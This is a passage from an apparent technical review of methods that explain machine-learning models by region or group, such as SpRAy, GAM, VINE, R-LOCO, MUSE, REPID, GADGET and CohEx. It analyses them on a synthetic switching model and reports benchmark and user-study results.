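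The closest published work concerns single predictions. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, study sufficient reasons when some combinations of features are impossible. Such constraints can make the number of minimal reasons exponential. Keeping only the reasons that cover the most inputs removes many redundant ones, but checking whether a reason is one of these is harder than checking ordinary sufficiency. Checking against a sample of inputs takes polynomial time, but the reasons may then fail outside the sample. A group known only through its members has the same problem, because feature values that determine the output for all current members may not determine it for a new one.

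## Grouping examples by the similarity of their explanations

One way to find groups is to explain every example separately and then cluster the explanations. This groups examples that the model treats alike, even if their feature values are very different. For example, two inputs to the switching model have identical LOCO scores if both have x6 = −0.5 and x3 = x4 = 0, but one has x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.7 and the other has x1 = −0.9 and x2 = −0.7. Conversely, moving x6 from −0.01 to 0.01 barely changes an input, but it shifts the scores from x1 and x2 to x3 and x4.

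In *SUBPLEX*, Chan, Yuan and colleagues (2018) built a visual tool for exploring such clusters. They expect the clusters to reveal the main reasons for a model's decisions, and the outliers to reveal cases decided for unusual reasons. They also acknowledge that there are many ways to cluster a data set. The result depends on the kind of explanation used and on the measure of similarity between explanations.

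### Heatmaps and the horse pictures

The best-known success of this approach is *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, in which Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers on a widely used benchmark. One was a neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises an image's local patterns in a long list of numbers. The two classifiers recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 82% and 80%.

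About a fifth of the horse pictures had a small copyright notice near the bottom, and the Fisher vector classifier relied on this source tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the classifier no longer recognised the horse in a picture when they removed the tag, and that it classified a picture of a sports car as a horse when they pasted the tag in.

Their method, SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), looks for such habits by clustering heatmaps, which show how much each pixel contributed to the output.

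1. Compute a heatmap for every image of one class. Lapuschkin and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the model and divides it among the pixels.
2. Shrink all heatmaps to the same size, such as 20 by 20.
3. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours and cluster the resulting network.
4. Estimate the number of clusters from the eigenvalues of the matrix D − W, where W records which heatmaps are linked and D how many links each one has. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of disconnected parts. A few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump indicate parts that are almost separate.

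For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four clusters of horse pictures. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two contained pictures with the source tag, with portrait pictures in one cluster and landscape pictures in the other. Clustering the pictures themselves gave only one cluster, so the groups came from the explanations.

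Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag from inspecting heatmaps by hand, so this result shows that SpRAy can find a known fault. SpRAy also found a fault that an inspection of heatmaps for all 20 classes had missed. The neural network needed square images, and padding the aeroplane pictures usually produced plain blue strips at the edges, which the network had learned to use. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

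SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, which is probably why the tag produced two clusters instead of one. A tag that appeared in a different place in every picture might not have formed a cluster. Someone also has to look at the images in each cluster to work out what they have in common.

### SHAP values and rankings

In tabular data, each position in an attribution refers to the same feature, so attributions are easier to compare. Lundberg, Erion and Lee clustered SHAP values in 2018. According to Britton's *VINE* (2019), they labelled the clusters by hand, for example as people whose predicted income is low because they are young and single.

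SHAP values can be positive or negative, which can hide the groups in the switching model. With the whole population as background, the Shapley value of x1 is 0.75 × x1 when x6 is negative and 0.25 × x1 when it is positive. Both average 0, as do the values of every other feature in each group. The two groups therefore have the same centre, so k-means cannot separate them and can only sort inputs by other differences, such as the signs of the contributions. Taking absolute values prevents the cancellation and gives the groups different centres.

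Global Attribution Mapping (GAM, not to be confused with the generalised additive models above) does discard the signs. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, divide each absolute attribution by the total, so that every explanation becomes a list of shares. They then treat it as a ranking of features. One of their two distances between explanations is

Σ wᵢ wⱼ, summed over all pairs of features i and j that the two explanations rank in opposite order.

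Here wᵢ is feature i's share in one explanation multiplied by its share in the other. This weight is meant to make disagreements about important features count for more. K-medoids then clusters the explanations. It resembles k-means, but the centre of each cluster is the explanation of one of its members, so a reader sees an actual case's explanation and the number of cases it represents.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on data in which feature A determined the class for half of the cases and feature B for the other half. GAM found groups of 953 and 1,047 cases. A's share of the central explanation was 0.93 in one group and 0.05 in the other. When A determined the class in 75% of cases, the larger group contained 72% of the cases.

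However, this distance treats explanations with no features in common as identical. If one explanation gives all the importance to feature A and another gives it all to feature B, both features get a weight of 0, so the distance is 0. GAM succeeded on the test data because the LIME explanations gave a small share to the useless feature, but the distance between the two central explanations is still only about 0.003. For the switching model's average LOCO scores on either side of x6 = 0, the distance is exactly 0, because x6 is the only feature with a positive score on both sides. GAM's other distance uses the same products as weights and has the same problem.

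The groups can differ very little on real data. For 1,000 mushrooms that a neural network classified as poisonous or not, GAM found three groups, but on average 8 of the 10 highest-ranked features were the same in all three.

### Clustering the curves for one feature

VINE (Britton, 2019) clusters the ICE curves for each feature. Each curve shows how the prediction for one case changes with that feature.

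1. Cluster the cases by the slopes of their curves.
2. For each cluster, find the single split on a single feature that best separates its members from everyone else, such as "weight above 3".
3. Merge clusters whose descriptions use the same feature and direction and nearly the same threshold.

For hourly bicycle rentals, the partial dependence curve peaks at the morning and evening rush hours. VINE found a cluster with much weaker peaks and labeled it as non-working days. In the switching model, the curves for x1 have slope 1 or 0, and the split "x6 below 0" separates them perfectly.

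Britton checked the descriptions against an independent measure of interaction on three data sets. Between 61% and 66% of the time, the feature in a description was among the three that interacted most strongly with the plotted feature, compared with 23% to 30% for a feature chosen at random. He also showed that descriptions of random clusters were much less accurate, which is evidence that VINE doesn't just find a plausible rule for any set of cases.

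Another test measured how well the sum of the curves reproduces the model's predictions. VINE's cluster curves did better than partial dependence on all three data sets and, surprisingly, better than each case's own ICE curves on two. The ICE curves may have done worse partly because adding them up counts effects shared by several features more than once.

VINE creates separate groups for every feature, so the same bicycle rental hour may belong to one group for temperature and to an unrelated group for wind speed. A single split also can't describe every cluster. In the switching model, each curve for x6 jumps by x3 + x4 − x1 − x2 at x6 = 0. The direction of the jump depends on all four features, so splitting on one of them gives only a rough guess of it.

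### R-LOCO

Amoukou and Brunel use LOCO scores for both the grouping and the explanation. Their 2026 method, R-LOCO (regional leave-one-covariate-out), has three steps.

1. Calculate every example's LOCO scores from squared errors. The scores form the example's new representation.
2. Cluster the examples in this explanation space. The default is affinity propagation, which chooses the number of clusters itself.
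3. Give every member of a cluster the cluster's average scores as its explanation.

For an input to the switching model with negative x6, exact models give the representation

(x1², x2², 0, 0, 0, ¼(x1 + x2 − x3 − x4)²).

The centre of the group is the average of these vectors, (1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0, 1/3). The centre for positive x6 is (0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3). The two centres have the same entry for x6, so an input is closer to the centre for negative x6 if its scores for x1 and x2 add up to more than its scores for x3 and x4. This is true of practically every input with negative x6, because its scores for x3 and x4 are 0.

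R-LOCO explains the input (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, any, −0.5) with the first of these centres. The input's own scores were 0.36 for x6 and 0.04 each for x1 and x2, but R-LOCO gives all three features equal scores. Its explanation of a single case is really a group explanation.

Amoukou and Brunel use this calculation to argue that clustering explanations finds the correct groups. But the calculation starts from those groups, so it only shows that k-means would keep them if it found them. The correct groups are not the best two clusters by the k-means criterion. The scores for x6 vary more than any others, from 0 to 4. Splitting off the 17% of inputs where this score exceeds 0.64 removes at least 27% of the total squared distance to the centre, while splitting by the correct groups removes only 23%. These inputs come equally from both sides of x6 = 0, so both clusters contain a mixture of the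 two formulas.

In the experiments, k-means with two clusters recovered the right features 98% of the time, so it must usually have found the correct groups. K-means can stop at a solution that isn't the best one, depending on its starting point. That may have helped here, and so may errors in the estimated scores. Results on the switching model hardly changed with 4, 8 or 20 clusters.

Clustering the inputs has a different problem, which is that nothing in them singles out x6. Splitting the inputs at x6 = 0 also produces the correct groups, but splitting any other feature at 0 is just as good by the k-means criterion.

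### Results on functions with known answers

Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on three functions, using 50 runs. If the formula that applied to an input used k features, they took the k features with the highest scores and measured what share of them the formula used. They left out features such as x6 that only decide which formula applies. The second function has ten features and one switch, like the switching model, but it includes squares and square roots. The interaction function is a sum of two parts:

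- 3√3 × x1x2 if x3 is positive, and √3 × x4x5 otherwise
- 3 × x6x7 if x8 is positive, and x9x10 otherwise.

| Method | Switching model | Second function | Interaction function |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO with the true groups | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| R-LOCO, clustering the importances | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| R-LOCO, tree-based clustering of importances | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| R-LOCO, clustering the inputs | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
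| Global LOCO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Shapley values | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

On the switching model, the Shapley values did no better than picking two of x1 to x5 at random, which would score 0.40. Exact Shapley values should score about 0.80.

R-LOCO tolerates some clustering mistakes. Amoukou and Brunel show that the error in a group's scores grows in proportion to the share of members that belong elsewhere. If 10% of the cluster for negative x6 came from the other side, x1 would score 0.30 instead of 1/3 and x3 would score 0.03 instead of 0. The ranking stays correct as long as fewer than half the members are misplaced.

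On the interaction function, clustering the importances was barely better than clustering the inputs. The true groups still scored 0.94, so the poor result must come mainly from the clustering. When a feature is in use, its average LOCO score is 3 for x1 and x2, 1 for x6 and x7, 1/3 for x4 and x5, and 1/9 for x9 and x10. K-means and similar methods give most weight to large differences, so they can easily miss whether x9 and x10 are in use. A method that split the inputs correctly at x3 = 0 and ignored x8 would score 0.75, which is more than R-LOCO achieved.

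### Is the comparison fair?

The benchmark's definition of a correct answer suits LOCO. A feature counts as important if the formula for the input uses it, and with exact models LOCO scores are 0 for features that the formula doesn't use, apart from the excluded switches. Shapley values instead measure how much each feature contributes to the difference between the output and the average. Someone who wants to know why an input's output is 0.4 rather than 1.6 would care most about x6, which the benchmark leaves out.

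The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, each example's own LOCO scores. With exact models, these would identify the right features for practically every input to all three functions, without clustering. Averaging over a cluster may reduce the noise in estimated scores, but the experiment doesn't measure this effect, so it is unclear how much of R-LOCO's advantage over Shapley values and LIME comes from the grouping and how much from using LOCO.

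Amoukou and Brunel propose judging a clustering by the variance of the scores within its clusters when the true groups are unknown. On the switching model, this variance averaged 0.002 when they clustered the importances and 0.012 when they clustered the inputs. A low variance means that a cluster's average describes its members well. But this variance is little help in deciding which representation finds the real groups, because clustering the importances is designed to make it small.

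Amoukou and Brunel also tested the methods on two real data sets. They trained XGBoost models, set the features that each method ranked highest to zero, and measured how much the error rose. R-LOCO did best on the Diabetes data. On California house prices, it did best for the top three features, but beyond those, a method that looks for regions where several explanation techniques agree did slightly better.

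For comparison, they also clustered SHAP values and gave each example its cluster's average. On the Diabetes data, this was no better than using each example's own SHAP values. They conclude that SHAP values contain too little information to find the groups, which may be right. But the averaging could also explain the result, since an average usually describes a case less accurately than the case's own explanation. If they averaged signed values, positive and negative contributions could also have cancelled, as happens in the switching model. The test is also rough for every method, because setting features to zero can create inputs unlike any in the data.

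R-LOCO is fast once trained. On the California data, it explained the test cases in 0.03 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for SHAP and 35 for LIME. Including training, however, R-LOCO took 34 seconds.

### Effects that change sign

LOCO scores can't distinguish between groups in which a feature has opposite effects. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a model that returns x2 when x1 is positive and −x2 when x1 is negative, where both features have a score of x2² on either side of x1 = 0. They suggest adding the signed differences f − f₋ⱼ to the representation, and say that a clustering algorithm can then easily separate the two sides.

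This works if x2 is always positive, but not if it is uniform on [−1, 1]. The signed difference for each feature equals the output, and the same output can occur on both sides. For example, the inputs (0.5, −0.6) and (−0.5, 0.6) both give −0.6. Both have scores of (0.36, 0.36) and signed differences of (−0.6, −0.6), although different formulas apply to them. Clustering can then only separate positive outputs from negative ones. Shapley values have the same problem, because they assign each feature half the output.

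A contribution depends on the feature's value and its effect, so a negative contribution may come from a negative value or a negative effect. A slope measures only the effect. The ICE curves for x2 have slope 1 on one side and −1 on the other, so VINE can separate the two groups of curves. Dividing the signed difference for x2 by x2 gives the same result in this model.

### Groups without a boundary

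Clustering explanations groups the existing cases but doesn't provide a rule for placing new ones. A new case can be assigned to the cluster whose centre is nearest to its explanation, but computing an R-LOCO explanation requires the case's outcome, which may not be known yet. Amoukou and Brunel therefore assign new cases by their distance to each cluster's members in the original features. Their formula adds up these distances, which favours small clusters because there are fewer distances to add. Using the average would avoid this.

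A bigger difficulty is that inputs with similar explanations need not be close together. Suppose one cluster contains inputs with x1 near 0.9 or −0.9, which have similar LOCO scores, and another contains inputs with x1 near 0. Based on its score, a new input with x1 = 0.8 belongs in the first cluster. But its average distance along x1 is 0.9 to the first cluster's members and only 0.8 to the second's, so assigning it by average distance may put it in the wrong cluster.

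Britton objected in 2019 that clusters of SHAP values come without automatically generated descriptions. A common response is to train a decision tree to predict the cluster labels from the features and use its splits as the description. This works well when the clusters follow the model's boundaries. For the correct groups in the switching model, the tree needs only the split at x6 = 0.

Amoukou and Brunel fitted such trees to clusters from the switching model. The tree for clusters of importances splits first on x6 at 0, while the tree for clusters of inputs splits first on x5, which the model doesn't use. They take this as evidence that clustering importances finds the real regions. But in the tree as printed, 78% of the inputs with positive x6, those with x4 above −0.56, get the same label as inputs with negative x6. Unless this is a misprint, the tree doesn't describe the two formulas.

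Some clusters have no short description of this kind. The 17% of inputs with an x6 score above 0.64 are those where x1 + x2 − x3 − x4 is above 1.6 or below −1.6. These boundaries are slanted, so a tree that splits on one feature at a time needs many splits to approximate them. A tree with no splits would be right for 83% of inputs, because it would assign every input to the larger cluster. A tree's accuracy is therefore informative only when compared with the share of inputs in the largest cluster.

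When a tree mislabels some cases, its leaves don't contain the same cases as the clusters it was meant to describe. A reader who uses the tree to find her group therefore needs the average explanation for her leaf, not for the original cluster.

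## Grouping examples by rules over their inputs

Clusters of attributions come without a rule for which inputs belong to them, so some methods divide the input space by conditions on the features instead, such as "over 60 with no previous loan" for a loan applicant. These methods judge each division by how uniformly the model behaves in the resulting regions. A new input can be assigned to its region by checking its features, without first computing an explanation for it. Anyone can test a region's explanation by running the model on new inputs that meet its condition.

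With ten yes-or-no attributes, a condition can require a yes, require a no or ignore each attribute, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 conditions and about 6 × 10²¹ ways to pick five of them as groups. Only 201 of these conditions mention at most two attributes, but numerical features add a choice of threshold to each. No method can try every combination, so every method needs a shortcut.

A readable condition can still be a poor way to group examples. Setzu and colleagues tested PARTREE, which uses a decision tree to split the inputs into compact, well-separated clusters but ignores the outcomes. When they fitted a logistic regression to each group, the average AUC on new cases was 0.640, compared with 0.674 for a single regression fitted to all cases.

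### Rules in two levels

*Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) presents MUSE, the method that lets a clinician choose the features that define the groups. MUSE describes a classifier with two levels of if-then rules. An outer condition defines a region of inputs, and inner rules give the class the model predicts there. For the sign of the switching model's output, an outer condition could be "x6 is negative" and an inner rule could be "if x1 and x2 are positive, the output is positive".

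MUSE first collects candidate conditions that hold for at least 1% of cases. It then looks for the set of rules with the highest score, which is a weighted sum of five rewards:

- few individual tests, such as "age is at least 50", in all the rules together
- few features that appear in both an outer condition and its inner rules
- few cases that satisfy more than one rule
- many cases that satisfy at least one rule
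- few cases where a rule and the model disagree.

In the experiments, an explanation could have at most 20 rules, five regions and seven tests per condition. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) had already proposed the same rules and objective under the name BETA.

Finding the best set of rules is NP-hard, so MUSE starts from a single rule and makes changes as long as they raise the score enough. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that this search reaches at least about a fifth of the best possible score, but an explanation with no rules would also meet that bound. A rule set earns points for staying below very high ceilings on complexity and on disagreement with the model. An empty set has neither, so it earns all of these points and misses only those for covering cases. With n cases, coverage is worth at most n points, while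 zero disagreement is worth n points for every possible pair of outer and inner conditions. If there are 100 candidates for each kind of condition and the weights are equal, the empty set scores more than 99.99% of the maximum.

The quality of the rules therefore depends on the weights, which Lakkaraju and colleagues tuned on held-back cases so that the rules covered at least 95% of them. They tested MUSE on a neural network trained on the health records of about 33,000 people to predict depression. MUSE's rules matched about 80% of the network's predictions with an average of ten tests per rule, while the other methods needed at least 20 to do as well. Ten tests are still a lot to keep in mind, given that the rules fail to match about a fifth of the network's predictions.

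Like other surrogates, rules that match every prediction may still name features that the model doesn't use. *How do I fool you?* (2019) extends MUSE to produce such explanations on purpose, replacing features that users would object to with ones they consider relevant.

### Can people use the rules?

Lakkaraju and colleagues asked 33 people questions about the depression network, such as whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to be classified as healthy. Each participant answered five questions using either a MUSE explanation, a decision set (an unordered collection of rules), or a decision list (in which a rule applies only if no earlier one does). Another 11 people answered the same questions using MUSE explanations whose outer conditions used the features in each question.

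| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE, regions adapted to the question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |
| MUSE, same regions for every question | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Decision set | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Decision list | 83.7% | 369 seconds |

An answer counted as correct if it followed from the rules on the screen, whether or not it was true of the network. The study therefore shows that people can read MUSE's rules quickly, but not that they understand the network better. If the 33 participants were divided evenly, each explanation received 55 answers, and MUSE's lead over the decision set is about three answers. The differences in time are more convincing. Adapting the regions to the question halved the time, which supports letting users choose the features, at least when they know what they want to ask.

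Another 12 people compared MUSE with LIME, and all preferred MUSE for answering such questions. This is unsurprising, because the questions were about regions and LIME's explanations don't include the region where they apply.

### Splitting until a feature has one effect

MUSE evaluates its rules by whether they reproduce the model's outputs. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) instead evaluates a region by whether a chosen feature has the same effect on all its members. It measures this effect with ICE curves, which show how the prediction for each case changes with the feature.

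1. Compute the curve for every case and subtract the curve's own average, so that only its shape counts.
2. For every other feature and every threshold, divide the cases in two and add up the spread of the curves in both parts.
3. Keep the split with the smallest total spread, and repeat the procedure within each part.

The spread in a region A is

Σᵥ Σᵢ (cᵢ(v) − c̄(v))²,

summed over a grid of values v and all cases i in A. Here cᵢ is the centred curve of case i and c̄ is the average curve in the region. If the feature doesn't interact with any other feature in the region, the centred curves are identical and the spread is 0.

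The earlier model returns x2 when x1 is positive and −x2 when x1 is negative. At x2 = t, half of the curves have the value t and half have the value −t, so their average is 0 and their variance is t². After a split at x1 = 0, all curves on the positive side have the value t and all those on the negative side have the value −t, so the variance is 0 in both regions. The split replaces the flat partial dependence curve with two lines, with slopes of 1 and −1. A split at x1 = 0.5 would remove only a third of the variance, because the region below 0.5 would still contain both kinds of curve.

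Herbinger and colleagues tested REPID on a function in which a feature has a slope of −8, plus 16 if a second feature is 0, and plus 8 if a third is positive. Given the four possible slopes, the second feature accounts for 80% of the spread and the third for 20%. They trained a random forest on 500 noisy cases. REPID split on the second feature, which removed 83.5% of the spread, and then on the third in both halves, which removed another 14%. They also applied VINE, which clusters the curves before looking for a description, and its result depended on the number of clusters. With two clusters, it found the split on the second feature. With five, which it merged into three, some groups still contained curves of different shapes.

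On real data, the regions can leave much of the spread unexplained. Herbinger and colleagues trained a random forest on the Titanic passenger list and examined how predicted survival depends on age. The partial dependence curve falls until about age 20 and then levels off. In REPID's regions, which are defined mainly by sex, class and fare, predicted survival falls steeply for men in the middle and lower classes but not for women in the upper and middle classes, whose predicted chances are high at every age. Together, the regions remove 64% of the spread.

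### One set of regions for several features

REPID finds separate regions for each feature, so a reader interested in six features may have to study six trees. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* with GADGET, a method that adds up the spread for all features of interest and chooses the split that reduces the total most.

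In the switching model, the average spread is 1/12 for each of x1 to x4, whose curves have a slope of 1 or 0, and 1/3 for x6, whose curves jump up or down at x6 = 0. The total is 2/3, and a single split at x6 = 0 removes all of it. The curves for x1 to x4 then agree within each region, and those for x6 are flat because neither region contains the jump. GADGET also found the right place to split in a neural network that Herbinger and colleagues trained on 500 noisy cases, in which one feature's slope was 3 or −3 depending on the sign of another feature. A single split at −0.003 removed 99% of the total spread.

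GADGET also works with SHAP values and accumulated local effects in place of ICE curves. Explanation methods give different results largely because they treat interactions differently. In the model that returns x2 or −x2, partial dependence attributes nothing to x2 at the input (0.5, 0.6), while the Shapley value of x2 is 0.3. When the population is restricted to inputs with positive x1, both methods attribute 0.6 to x2. More generally, Herbinger and colleagues show that the regional curves for partial dependence and SHAP coincide once no interactions remain, provided the SHAP values are computed by drawing absent features independently of the known ones. Laberge and colleagues designed their 2024 functional-decomposition trees to find regions where explanation methods agree.

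The choice of curve matters when features are strongly correlated. Herbinger and colleagues repeated the test with slopes of 3 and −3 on 1,000 cases, varying the correlation between the two interacting features. Up to a correlation of 0.7, every version of GADGET made its first split on the right feature in all 30 runs. At 0.9, the version with ICE curves chose the wrong feature in 30% of runs when the model was a neural network. The version with accumulated local effects always chose the right feature. Like partial dependence, ICE curves include unrealistic cases, for which a neural network's predictions can be almost arbitrary.

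Searching over more features also creates more chances to split on noise. To reduce this risk, Herbinger and colleagues propose screening the features first. They shuffle the outcomes, retrain the model and measure the spread of each feature's curves, repeating this 100 times. A feature passes if its spread in the original model exceeds 95% of the values from the shuffled data.

They tried the screening on data in which two features interact and a third is nearly a copy of one of them. GADGET split on all three features without screening, but only on the two interacting features with it. This is an improvement if the aim is to learn about the process that generated the data. But the fitted model may have used the near-copy, in which case a split on it describes the model correctly.

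### When no single split helps

REPID and GADGET are greedy: they choose the best next split without considering the splits that could follow. This worked in REPID's simulation because the second and third features each added something to the slope, so splitting on either one made the curves more alike. Greedy splitting can fail when the features' effects on the slope are multiplied together instead of added.

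Suppose a model returns x3 × sign(x1) × sign(x2), with independent features that are uniform on [−1, 1]. Its output is x3 when x1 and x2 have the same sign and −x3 when they don't. At x3 = t, half of the curves for x3 have the value t and half have the value −t, so their variance is t². If we split at x1 = 0, x2 is still positive for half of the inputs on each side and negative for the rest, so the variance on each side is still t². The same is true of any other threshold on x1 or x2.

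| Regions | Slopes of the curves for x3 | Variance at x3 = t |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 1 and −1, equally common | t² |
| Split at x1 = 0 | 1 and −1, equally common in each half | t² |
| Split at x1 = 0, then at x2 = 0 | one slope in each quarter | 0 |

A tree that requires an immediate gain would stop before the first split and report a flat effect for x3. Herbinger and colleagues prove that GADGET reaches zero spread "after sufficiently many iterations" if it can split on every feature involved in the interactions, but this doesn't help if a stopping rule ends the search first. The reader would at least get a warning, because both methods report the share of the spread that their regions remove, which here would be 0.

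In a finite sample, some split will look slightly useful by chance, so the tree may start in an arbitrary place. If its first split is at x1 = 0.5, a split at x2 = 0 separates the curves perfectly where x1 is above 0.5 but removes only a ninth of the spread where x1 is below it. The tree needs two more splits at x1 = 0 and ends up with six regions instead of four.

GADGET can avoid the problem if x1 and x2 are also features of interest. Each of the three features then contributes 1/3 to the total spread. A split at x1 = 0 leaves the spread of the curves for x2 and x3 unchanged, but it makes the curves for x1 flat on both sides, so the total falls from 1 to 2/3. Splitting both halves at x2 = 0 removes the remaining spread. If x3 is the only feature of interest, GADGET can't avoid the problem, because it then works exactly like REPID.

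Looking two splits ahead would also solve the problem, but it takes far more computation. With ten features and 100 thresholds for each, a greedy step compares 1,000 splits. A search that also tries every next split in both halves makes about 2 million comparisons.

### Slanted borders

Splitting on one feature at a time produces box-shaped regions, which have borders that are easy to state but fit some models badly. Suppose the switching model chose its formula by the sign of x5 + x6 instead of the sign of x6. The best single-feature split, at x5 = 0 or x6 = 0, would remove only a quarter of the spread in the curves of x1. Four boxes could remove 58% and eight boxes 78%, but a single cut along the line x5 + x6 = 0 would remove all of it.

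MUSE's inner rules have the same difficulty even in the original switching model. Where x6 is negative, the sign of the output changes along the slanted line x1 + x2 = 0. Dividing x1 into five equal intervals and cutting x2 once in each approximates this line with ten rules and gets 5% of cases wrong. Doing the same for positive x6 brings the total to 20 rules, the most that Lakkaraju and colleagues allowed. Reducing the error to 1% in this way would take 100 rules.

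Conditions that combine features can describe such borders exactly. State and colleagues allow trees to split on weighted sums, such as the room temperature plus the heater's contribution in their water example. That sum is easy to understand because both quantities are temperatures. The condition "0.4 × age − 0.02 × income + 3 × number of loans is above 12" is just as precise, but an applicant would learn little from it about what her group has in common.

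The ε-maps algorithm, which Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan published in 2022, also uses slanted cuts. According to Setzu and colleagues, it works as follows.

1. Find an approximate convex hull of the cases, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them, and explain the model's output at each of its corners.
2. If these explanations vary by less than a chosen limit, treat the cases as one group.
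3. Otherwise, cut the cases in two with the flat surface that makes the explanations on the two sides differ most, and repeat the procedure for each part.
4. Average the individual explanations in each final group.

The limit lets a user decide how much variation to accept within a group, but the corners may not be typical of the cases between them. A model that used a different formula only near the middle of the data could pass the test, and an average over the whole group would then mix two kinds of behaviour. The cuts determine which side a new input falls on, but ε-maps provides no readable description of its groups. Setzu and colleagues found no published implementation of ε-maps or MUSE and left both out of their experiments, so there is no direct comparison with GROUX.

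## Recomputing the explanations inside each group

Methods that cluster attributions usually compute them once, before any groups exist, using the whole population as background data. A group's average explanation then partly reflects how the model treats cases outside the group. Meng and colleagues conclude that groups and explanations have to be found together. This is circular, because the Shapley values for a group should be computed with that group as the background, but which cases belong to the group depends on their Shapley values.

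The switching model and the earlier variant that returns 10(x3 + x4) when x6 is positive give the same output whenever x6 is negative. Their Shapley values still differ at (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, any, −0.5).

| Background | Formula for positive x6 | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | x3 + x4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.30 |
| All inputs | 10(x3 + x4) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | −3.90 |
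| Inputs with x6 negative | either | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging over the group doesn't remove the problem. Among inputs with negative x6, the average size of the Shapley value of x3 rises from 0.125 in the switching model to 1.25 in the variant. Meng and colleagues call this leakage. LIME has the same problem, because some of the altered copies it makes of an input fall outside the group.

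With the group as background, both models get the same explanation, although x6 then scores 0.

### The criteria

Meng and colleagues built CohEx to prevent leakage. It turns an existing method for explaining single cases into one for explaining groups. The team judges group explanations by five criteria.

- **Generalizability:** the group's explanation should be close to those of its members. The measure is the within-group error, which is the average squared distance between a case's explanation and its group's average explanation.
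- **Conciseness:** there should be few groups.
- **Disjoint groups:** each group should occupy its own part of the input space.
- **Locality:** a group's explanation should stay the same if the model changes only outside the group. To test this, Meng and colleagues replace some of the model's outputs outside the group with random ones. The locality loss is the resulting squared change in the explanation, added up over the groups.
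- **Stability:** reruns should produce similar groups, and adding one random case to a group should barely change its explanation.

CohEx looks for groups that minimise

within-group error + λ √(max(k − k*, 0) / n),

where k is the number of groups, k* the number the user wants and n the number of cases. The weight λ sets the penalty for exceeding k*. To compute the error, CohEx explains each case with only its own group as background.

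Meng and colleagues say that setting k* to 1, with a large enough λ, gives a global explanation, and that setting it to n gives individual ones. Setting k* to n doesn't work for SHAP, because each case is then its own background and every feature scores 0. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) describes the same effect for backgrounds weighted towards the neighbourhood of a case. The attributions add up to the model's output for the case minus its average output over the neighbourhood, so they shrink to zero as the neighbourhood narrows.

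### The loop

CohEx forms its groups by supervised clustering. This method uses the features to assign each case to the group with the nearest centre, then judges the grouping by a second set of values, normally class labels. CohEx uses the explanations in place of labels, so it looks for centres whose surrounding cases have similar explanations.

1. Pick random cases as centres and assign every case to the nearest one.
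2. Explain each case again, using only the members of its group as background, and average the results within each group.
3. Search for better centres, given the new explanations. The search adds or removes one centre at a time and keeps changes that help.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss has stopped falling for a set number of rounds.
5. Restart several times from new random centres and return the result with the lowest loss.

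This method can assign a new case to a group by its features, whereas clustering explanations alone requires explaining the case first. But the borders between groups lie halfway between neighbouring centres and are usually slanted, so a reader gets a typical case for each group rather than a condition such as "x6 is negative".

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the loop is not guaranteed to converge. K-means always converges because both of its steps reduce the same sum of squares. In CohEx, step 2 changes the explanations that step 3 has just grouped, which can undo the improvement. For example, when the switching model's inputs are already in the correct groups, changing the background from the whole population to each input's own group raises the within-group error of the SHAP values from 0.50 to 0.67. The stopping rule ensures that the algorithm ends, but the final grouping may not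 be the best one.

Chang, Fishman and Neel (2023), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, show why fixed scores are easier to search. They look for subgroups in which a feature matters much more or much less than in the data overall. Finding the most extreme subgroup is NP-hard in the worst case. Their algorithm has a guarantee if it can call a solver for a related classification problem and if a feature's importance in a group is the sum of the members' fixed scores. When the scores are recomputed inside the group, adding one case can change every member's score, so the guarantee no longer applies.

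Recomputing is also slow. The running time is proportional to the number of restarts, the number of rounds in each, the number of groups and the time needed to explain each group. Meng and colleagues warn that it is especially long when the explanation method relies on sampling.

### Results on bicycle rentals

Meng and colleagues trained an XGBoost model to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the season and the weather, and explained it with SHAP. Every method produced four groups. The method in the third row of the table uses the same supervised clustering as CohEx, but runs it once and never recomputes the SHAP values.

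| Method | Within-group error | Locality loss | Agreement between reruns | Change after adding a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VINE, adapted | 0.66 | 3.60 | 80% | 3.08 |
| REPID, adapted | 1.16 | 2.53 | 100% | 2.11 |
| Clustering without recomputing | 0.48 | 3.19 | 39% | 2.60 |
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 44% | 0.10 |

The clearest gain from recomputing is in locality, which it is designed to improve. The loss fell from 3.19 to 0.50. Some loss probably remains because SHAP mixes feature values from different members of a group, which can produce inputs outside that group.

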